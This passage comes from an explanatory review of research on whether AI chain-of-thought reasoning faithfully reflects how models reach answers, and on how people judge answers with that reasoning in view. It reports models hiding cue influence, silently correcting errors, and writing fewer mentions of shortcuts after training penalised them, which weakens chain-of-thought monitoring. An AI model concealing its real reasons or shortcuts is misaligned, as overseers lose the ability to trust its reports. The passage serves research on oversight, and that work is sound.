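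The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, and this could produce the same pattern without any rationalising. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began. Either way, the problem is visible only when chains are compared, because each looks fine alone. An analyst could ask "Is this login suspicious?" and "Is this login normal?" in separate conversations, and distrust the tool if it answers yes to both.

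Models sometimes make an error in their written reasoning and then correct it without saying so, as in the triangle miscalculation that Barez and colleagues describe. In another case, a word problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y, then continued with the correct value of 140. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such corrections in five models without extended reasoning. They flagged at most 0.12% of correct answers on GSM8K, between 0.44% and 2.07% on a set of harder school mathematics problems, and up to 2.14% on university and school questions in mathematics and physics.

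They treat this as a negative result because the models had probably seen many of the questions in training and may have memorized the answers. A memorized answer with faulty steps is still a mismatch, but it is little evidence of how models handle new material such as a login record. Some of the flagged errors are also trivial. In one, Llama 3.3 wrote that someone should stand at least a foot outside a dragon's range, then never used that statement.

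On very hard problems, a model may make an unjustified leap, such as checking a few small cases and then continuing as if it had proved the general rule. The researchers looked for such leaps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. A judge model marked suspicious steps, and a researcher then reviewed them. The researchers later repeated the search with a stronger judge model.

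| Model | Correct answers | Leaps confirmed by a researcher | Leaps found with the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) | 24 (34.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 | 5 (4.4%) | 26 (22.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79 | 3 (3.8%) | 22 (27.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) | 17 (9.9%) |

The reasoning versions did better with both judges, but the rates themselves are very uncertain.

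A leap doesn't necessarily make a chain unfaithful either, because the model may have relied on the bad argument. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the strongest models were aware of their errors, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as illogical in all 13 of its confirmed cases when it reviewed them in a new conversation. This is weak evidence, because Claude also marked a step as illogical in 40 of the other 56 solutions.

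### Changing the written steps

In 2023, Anthropic researchers tried a more direct approach, which was to edit the chain and see whether the answer changed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of change:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer was already the same, the remaining sentences had made no difference.
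- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 24% of 30% is 7.2%. They changed the 24% to 20%, after which the model calculated 6% and chose the wrong option.
- They reworded the chain, in case the model had hidden information in its phrasing. Accuracy stayed about the same.
- They replaced the chain with dots, which did not improve accuracy over having no chain at all.

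In the first two tests, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. In the table, a dependence score of 0 means that cutting the chain short never changed the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
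| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model depended least on its chain where it could already answer without one. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models were usually less faithful by these measures, and that faithfulness was lower on easier addition problems. The model is now obsolete, but this pattern still matters for deciding when to trust a chain. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the model's answers without making more of them right, so the model's dependence on its chain doesn't simply reflect how much the chain improves accuracy.

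Like Zaman and Srivastava's tests, these measure whether a chain of thought influences the answer, not whether it accurately describes the model's internal reasoning. The made-up cosine would pass because changing 0.8 would change the result. A chain that has no effect on the answer would fail, even though it could still be accurate.

A test from September 2026 looks inside the model instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five open models of up to 9 billion parameters twice on each question, with and without a chain. They used a tool that splits activations into features, which they call concepts, and identified the concepts active in both runs when the model was about to answer. Then they removed these shared concepts from the run without a chain:

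**Δp = probability of the answer − probability after removing the shared concepts**

If removing the concepts that were also active after the written reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.35, Δp is 0.55, and the answer depended heavily on those concepts. Removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. But overlap predicted the size of Δp poorly. Questions with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than questions in general to have an above-median effect, so an explanation can share concepts with the model's computation without those concepts driving the answer. Some concepts that did drive the answer never appeared in the text.

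Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as a sign of faithfulness, which seems too generous. Suppose a model wrote out the carrying method for 36 + 59 before answering. The concept "ends in 5" would probably be active with and without the written steps, and removing it would lower the probability of 95. The chain would score well even if the model had used its table and its estimate instead. The test also excludes questions where the chain changed the model's answer.

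### Why the description differs from the computation

Each layer of a model performs many operations at once, while text is sequential. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several paths for almost every prompt they examined. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. But their graph of the model's computation also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. A model that wrote "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would correctly describe one path but leave out the other.

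Models can rely heavily on such shortcuts. In a study described by Pan and colleagues, performance on questions that require two facts fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the direct associations between the question and the answer.

As with erasure tests, this redundancy makes explanations harder to test, because changing the written step about Texas may not change the answer even if the model used it. Zaman and Srivastava use the same fact about transformers to defend incomplete chains. Their defence works for a chain that leaves out a duplicate path, but not for one that describes a path the model never used, as with the carried 1 or the made-up cosine.

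### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The best argument for reading a chain-of-thought concerns problems that a model can't solve without one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, sets out this argument.

Inside a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A model with 48 layers can perform at most 48 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it writes its next token. The first layer can then use that token, and the process starts again. After 100 tokens, the longest possible sequence is about 4,800 layers. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers has to pass through the text.

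Theory supports this. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve some problems once the input is large enough. One such problem is working out whether a chain of connections links two points in a network. A security team might ask this about two computers.

The experiments fit the argument too. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain-of-thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) describes a similar result from Google DeepMind, where chains were more faithful when the task required them.

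The argument applies only to solving a hard problem, not to producing an answer to one. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not compute the cosine, but it could easily make up a number that led to 4. Korbak and colleagues also point out that only some of the reasoning has to be in the text, and the rest may stay in the activations. Even if the argument holds, people may not be able to understand what the model writes. Models usually write readable reasoning because they learned from human text, and further training could change that.

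It also applies least to quick verdicts. A model can probably label one login record "suspicious" without writing anything, so its chain of thought need not contain its real reasons. Reconstructing an intruder's movements from hundreds of log entries is more likely to require written steps, so an analyst has more reason to read them.

The range of tasks that require written steps is also shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models now solve much harder problems without them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. This doesn't refute the argument about layers, but a task that required written steps from last year's model may not require them from a current one.

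### Training a model on what it writes

On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write down its real reasons, but training can change that tendency. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the chain contained. Such training puts no direct pressure on the chain to look good. If a developer also rewards chains for being short, polite or free of alarming content, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

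Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, and that the penalty reduced openly discussed shortcuts by 61%. It did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts. This is compatible with the argument about hard problems, because a shortcut saves work and so needs little written reasoning. But it is a serious problem for anyone who checks a chain of thought for signs of carelessness, since fewer mentions of shortcuts could mean that the model took fewer or that it disclosed fewer.

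The pressure can also be indirect. The same parameters produce the chain and the final answer, so training a model to give answers people like may affect its reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show chains to users. Users could report problems they notice, but their complaints might also lead developers to train the reasoning to look safe.

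## People judging answers with the reasoning in view

A chain-of-thought that misdescribes how a model reached its answer might still help a person notice that the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing people right and wrong answers and varying how much of the reasoning they see.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Suppose a security team reviews 100 verdicts from an AI tool that is right 60% of the time. When the team can't see the tool's reasoning, it accepts 70% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. When it can see the reasoning, it accepts 85% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones.

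| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 60) | 42 | 51 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (of 40) | 24 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 67 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 40) | 16 | 24 |

The team makes one more correct decision per 100, but it now acts on 24 wrong verdicts instead of 16, an increase of half. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, then:

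**change in correct decisions = p × change in acceptance of right verdicts − (1 − p) × change in acceptance of wrong verdicts**

Here that is 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the same two changes would add 11.5 percentage points, and the reasoning would look very helpful. But the team would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between its two acceptance rates shrinks from 30 points to 25 in both cases. With the better tool, the team would decide correctly 80.5% of the time, while accepting every answer unread would be correct 90% of the time. A study therefore has to include plenty of wrong answers and report the two acceptance rates separately.

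*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reports that earlier research found that highlights in a chain-of-thought can help people recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive.

### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer without it. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

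Each participant saw one of five displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full chain-of-thought
- the answer with a summary of that chain, which is close to what commercial products show
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued afterwards that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements |
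|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Full chain-of-thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this for chain-of-thought. People who saw the full chain accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and many more right ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also say that reasoning traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was lower with the full chain (41.9%)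 than with the answer alone (47.3%), which had the highest share of the five conditions.

They recommend the two-sided explanation because, they say, it was the only display that made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary also did both, by smaller margins. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so people shown the two-sided explanation rejected only about seven more than people shown the answer alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the full chain is less likely to be chance. Still, no group judged much more than 60% of answers correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

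The participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They called the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more often than any other display, although a different model had written it afterwards. They called the full chain helpful least often, in 56.5% of cases. When they found a chain helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

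A muddled chain may indicate that the model is struggling, and some readers seem to have noticed this. *ReTrace* (2025) tested visual layouts for reasoning, and some participants likewise reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation. A tidy summary could remove this signal. In the exam study, the summary group was slightly less accurate than the group with the full chain, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

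Familiarity with the problem also mattered. Participants who said they could not solve a problem were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full chain. Those who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% with the full chain. These subgroups are small, but experts may well gain less from the reasoning than novices.

Reading a model's reasoning may also lead experts to neglect what only they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) gives its main finding in the title. In the login case, the analyst might know that the payroll team is at a conference in Lisbon this week, but give that too little weight after reading a fluent argument that the login was a break-in. In the study, a model rewrote long reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro as a short first-person narrative of someone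 working out the decision, so the result probably applies more to polished summaries than to raw chains.

### Planted errors

In the exam study, nobody controlled what was wrong with the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted the errors themselves. They recruited 800 people online and showed each of them a single case, consisting of a picture, a short description of a situation, a chain-of-thought about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. Some chains were sound. The researchers had altered the others in one of three ways:

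- Omission: the chain skips an important premise or step.
- Contradiction: the chain conflicts with something it stated earlier.
- Hallucination: the chain mentions a detail that is not in the picture or the description.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Chain | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
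|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of people reported an error where there was none, the true detection rate for omissions is probably well below 39.4%. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to think of what ought to be there. A reader can check for a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and for an invented detail by looking at the picture. A chain-of-thought about the Lisbon login can leave out that the user passed a second identity check and still read as smoothly as a complete one. The same is true of a chain that leaves out a hint.

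Omissions were also the most common error in chains that six models wrote without any tampering. Some may be reasonable shortcuts, since a writer doesn't have to spell out every obvious step. Park and colleagues accept that participants may have seen some planted omissions the same way.

People who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as for sound chains. People who noticed one gave 3.30 and 1.99. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). Agreeing with a verdict may make readers less careful, but finding an error may also make them disagree. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the two effects.

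They also varied the tone of the chains. People reported errors in 50.4% of chains with words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of neutral chains and 40.5% of chains with words such as "definitely". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages include chains without errors, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, not only from more missed errors.

The study can't show whether people would have judged better without the reasoning, because no group judged without it and moral questions often have no agreed answer. It probably overstates how many errors people notice in practice, since it asked every participant directly whether there was an error.

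### Guessing which steps mattered

Readers may also use a chain-of-thought to work out what the model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a chain influenced a later one. They used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school-level word problems, and measured influence as follows:

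1. Choose a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence, leaving the rest in place.
2. Have the model write the target sentence again, always choosing the most likely next token so that chance plays no part.
3. If the new sentence has a clearly different meaning, count the deleted sentence as an influence.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, picking the one influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and taking longer over a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

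In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model wrote something beginning "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target sentence. A natural but incorrect choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem.

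This result is less damning than it sounds, because the question also gives the length of a sprint, so the model still has it when the sentence repeating it is deleted. Like other erasure tests, this one makes duplicated information look irrelevant. Deleting the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but it may only have changed the order of the steps. Participants scored below chance on Qwen's chains (20.9%, compared with 37.8% on R1's), which would make sense if they were choosing sentences with relevant content and the test favoured other kinds.

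So the participants may have understood the arguments, but they couldn't predict how the model would behave if a sentence were missing.

### Changing the layout or the text

A long chain-of-thought is tedious to read, and several groups have tried to present it better. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning steps the same and changed only how they looked. They gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school-level word problems, either in plain text or in one of three interactive layouts. All three layouts put the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

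| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram with arrows between quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked all of them wrong without reading would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. The first column could therefore reflect greater suspicion instead of better judgement. The second is much better evidence, because a lucky guess rarely hits the faulty step when a solution has four to seven. The differences in time were not significant. (The paper reports an identical test statistic for accuracy, faulty steps and time, which is presumably a mistake.)

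Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that plain chain-of-thought works best. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats, inserted one error into some of the texts, and asked 50 people to find it.

| Format | Faulty step identified | False alarms on correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
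|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One chain, with the share of other chains that agree | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. However, each false-alarm rate is based on about 25 judgements, so the difference between 7.7% and 19.2% is about three people. The rates for finding the faulty step differ more, but they are not fully comparable because only two of the formats had errors inserted into the factual questions.

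The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same content, while Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new text for each format.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write reasoning steps that each contained everything a reader needed to check it, with clickable links to earlier steps. In a test with 80 people, participants rated this version as more useful and easier to use than plain chain-of-thought. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the plain version. The difference was not significant, so the test showed no benefit from the new format for judging answers. Schröppel suggests that the added length may have offset any gain, since the text was about three times as long as the plain version.

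*ReTrace* found no gain in accuracy from its two layouts either, but its questions were too easy to reveal one. People shown the raw chain were already right in 17 of 18 cases.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) proposed that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, which could account for such mixed results. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person would have to solve the maze to be sure. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

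Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, one drawn path is no longer enough to check the answer, because the person would also have to find the routes to the other two exits and compare them. Highlighted words in a film review have a similar weakness. They may show why a model called the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether it is.

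Fok and Weld applied the rule to 29 tasks from earlier studies, asking whether people working with the AI did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed checking. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation had also been enough. This suspiciously neat split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already known.

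They also argue that, for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. Suppose the login tool writes "the laptop is not in the inventory" and links to the inventory. This helps the analyst even if the model relied on the hour of the login. A faithful explanation, such as "the hour field is 02", would let the analyst discount the verdict, but the login could still be an attack, and the analyst would have to investigate from scratch. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions, when the analyst needs to learn what kinds of login the tool gets wrong.

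#### Why people skip the check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add an account of people's motives. On their view, overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Put as a formula, checking is worthwhile if:

**chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of a wrong decision > cost of checking**

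Suppose the login tool is wrong one time in five, checking reveals half of its errors, and a wrong decision wastes an hour of work. Checking a verdict then prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes of wasted work, so it saves an analyst time only if the check takes less than six minutes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits from a maze was the right one, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

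- A highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones, where people had less need of it.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. They contained the same path, but following them took more effort.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.
- When a wrong path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

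These results support the argument well, but the task was unusually favourable. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so the explanation always contained a visible mistake. But a chain-of-thought can lead to a wrong verdict by omitting something, even if every sentence in it is true. The blue line also required someone who already knew where the mistake was. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an interface that marks faulty steps automatically and shows how their effects spread, but it can help only with errors the software finds. Park and colleagues found that models, like people, detect omissions less reliably than contradictions.

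#### How well the argument fits

The argument explains several of the other results. Zhou and colleagues' layouts put each number next to where it came from, which makes it quicker to check, and people found more of the faulty steps. Readers in Park and colleagues' study caught the errors they could check against the text or the picture and missed most of those they couldn't. Each of Schröppel's steps was easier to check, but there was far more to read.

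The exam study is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's rule. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't check, so the explanations should not have helped, yet correct judgements rose from 53.8% to 60.4% with the full chain. This may be chance, or people who can't solve a physics problem may still notice when an argument contradicts itself. Fok and Weld allow for the second possibility by treating checkability as a matter of degree, which is sensible but makes their rule hard to refute.

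If the two-sided explanation does help, one possible reason is that the argument against the answer may supply a consideration that the chain left out, so the reader doesn't have to think of it. But a model can also generate arguments against right answers, and people accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided explanation (67.7%) than with the full chain (75.0%).

A login tool could use both ideas. It could show each claim beside the record that supports it, such as "unknown device" next to the inventory entry and the date the inventory was last updated. The analyst could then see within seconds that the inventory was three weeks old and might not include a new loaned laptop. The tool could also present the strongest case that the login was normal, which might include the second identity check that its reasoning left out.

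## Asking a model what would have changed its answer

The analyst can also ask the model which detail was decisive, or what would have made it call this login normal. With ordinary security software, the analyst could look up the answer in a record, such as a log of the rule that raised the alert. A language model keeps no such record. It generates its reply from the conversation so far, just as it generated the verdict. The reply may draw on whatever produced the verdict, but there is no guarantee that it does.

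The model may no longer have its earlier reasoning. In an example conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, earlier questions and answers carry over to the next step, but the system discards the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *context windows* describes similar behaviour for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build on earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back, so the analyst would have to ask the vendor whether its software does this. Without that reasoning, the model has to explain the verdict from the login record and the word "suspicious", much as a colleague who had not made the decision would.

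The reply is still useful because it implies a prediction the analyst can test. If the foreign location was decisive, the model should label the same login "normal" when it comes from the clerk's home city.

### Testing the reply on a changed record

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answer to a changed input. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was factually correct, but it would mislead a reader into expecting the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said was not hard to find.

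The test has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question, and obtain its answer and an explanation.
2. Write changed versions of the question to which the explanation should apply.
3. Have a person or another model predict the answer to each version from the explanation. Drop any version about which the explanation implies nothing.
4. Run the remaining versions through the original model.
5. Count the share of correct predictions, which Chen and colleagues call precision.

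Step 4 needs a new conversation for each version. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider this essential because an earlier answer in the same conversation can bias the next one.

Suppose the model tells the analyst that the foreign location was decisive, when its verdict really depends on the hour. The analyst makes four changes, one at a time:

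| Change to the record | Prediction from the explanation | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon to the clerk's home city | Normal | Suspicious |
| 02:40 to 14:40 | Suspicious | Normal |
| Unknown laptop to the clerk's own | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Lisbon to Madrid | Suspicious | Suspicious |

The first row alone shows that the location was not decisive. Overall, two of the four predictions are right, which sounds like partial success. But someone who ignored the explanation and always predicted "suspicious" would have been right three times. A fair score therefore compares accuracy with and without the explanation:

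**gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

Here the gain is (0.50 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = −1, so the explanation was worse than none. "The hour was decisive" would have led to four correct predictions and a gain of 1, the maximum.

A high score shows that an explanation describes the model's behaviour, not necessarily its internal process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1. The model had used a different method, but the explanation would not mislead anyone about its answers to other sums.

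### How much explanations improve predictions

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84% on yes-or-no questions. Chain-of-thought did no better than explanations written after the answer (81.1% against 83.9%), which is surprising because only chain-of-thought can influence the answer. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how convincing people found it (a correlation of about 0.02). The precision figures lack a baseline, so they don't show how much the explanations contributed.

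*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, help predict their answers. Five other models made the predictions. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from existing datasets, such as descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two details. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. The average was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

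In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. About 6–8% of the largest commercial models' explanations misled all five predictors in this way.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That seems right, but about nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on such knowledge. When the analyst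 asks why, the model's reply may be mostly a sensible guess at why any model would find the login suspicious.

People may benefit less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing the question a second time, but it is a bad sign if an explanation makes people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

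### Asking for the smallest change

A model asked "What would have changed your answer?" has to name the change itself. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tried this with seven models on simplified cases, such as judging from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There were few enough combinations of these details to run each model on all of them, so the researchers knew exactly where its answers changed.

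When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the verdict, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on the income data, but were usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases when asked what would make a cheaper house worth over $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%, because the suggested changes were mostly too small. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question, so random variation doesn't explain the failures.

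In the login case, the model's answer might be that it would have returned "normal" for a login at ten in the morning from the clerk's office on the usual laptop. This is probably true but doesn't tell the analyst which detail mattered. A more specific answer, such as "any time after 06:00", would be more useful if it were right, but the analyst would have to run the record with the time changed to check.

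Larger models may be better at saying what would have changed their answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own verdicts. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. But changing "terrible" to "wonderful" would reverse almost any model's verdict on a review, so this task requires little self-knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found no clear effect of size among commercial models.

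Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its key reasons before making the edit. The edits then more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often.

### Training models to explain themselves predictably

Since researchers can score explanations by running changed inputs, they can also train models on the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters:

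1. Make pairs of questions. In one setting, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
2. Run the model on both questions.
3. Show another model the first question with its reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second. Count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.
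4. If it is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning until the prediction succeeds, with up to ten attempts. For cues, the rewriting instructions tell it to state the cue's influence openly.
5. Train the model to write the successful versions and avoid the unsuccessful ones, then repeat.

The training discourages the model from hiding that it followed a cue, but not from following it. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last donut was wrong and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning and gave an answer that agreed with it, but didn't say that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is usually considered unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

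Hase and Potts measured the results for cues with a score that penalises both missed influences and false alarms:

**score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)**

This score typically rose by about 35 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that a reader model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Telling the models to be faithful, or even describing the test to them, helped much less. The models also improved on cues that the training had not included.

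Other results were weaker:

- For cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57. For cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34 to 72 in the same experiment.
- For the related questions, predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. On two of four datasets, this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. On MMLU, the school and university questions, there was no improvement.
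- Training on cues did not help with related questions, or the reverse.

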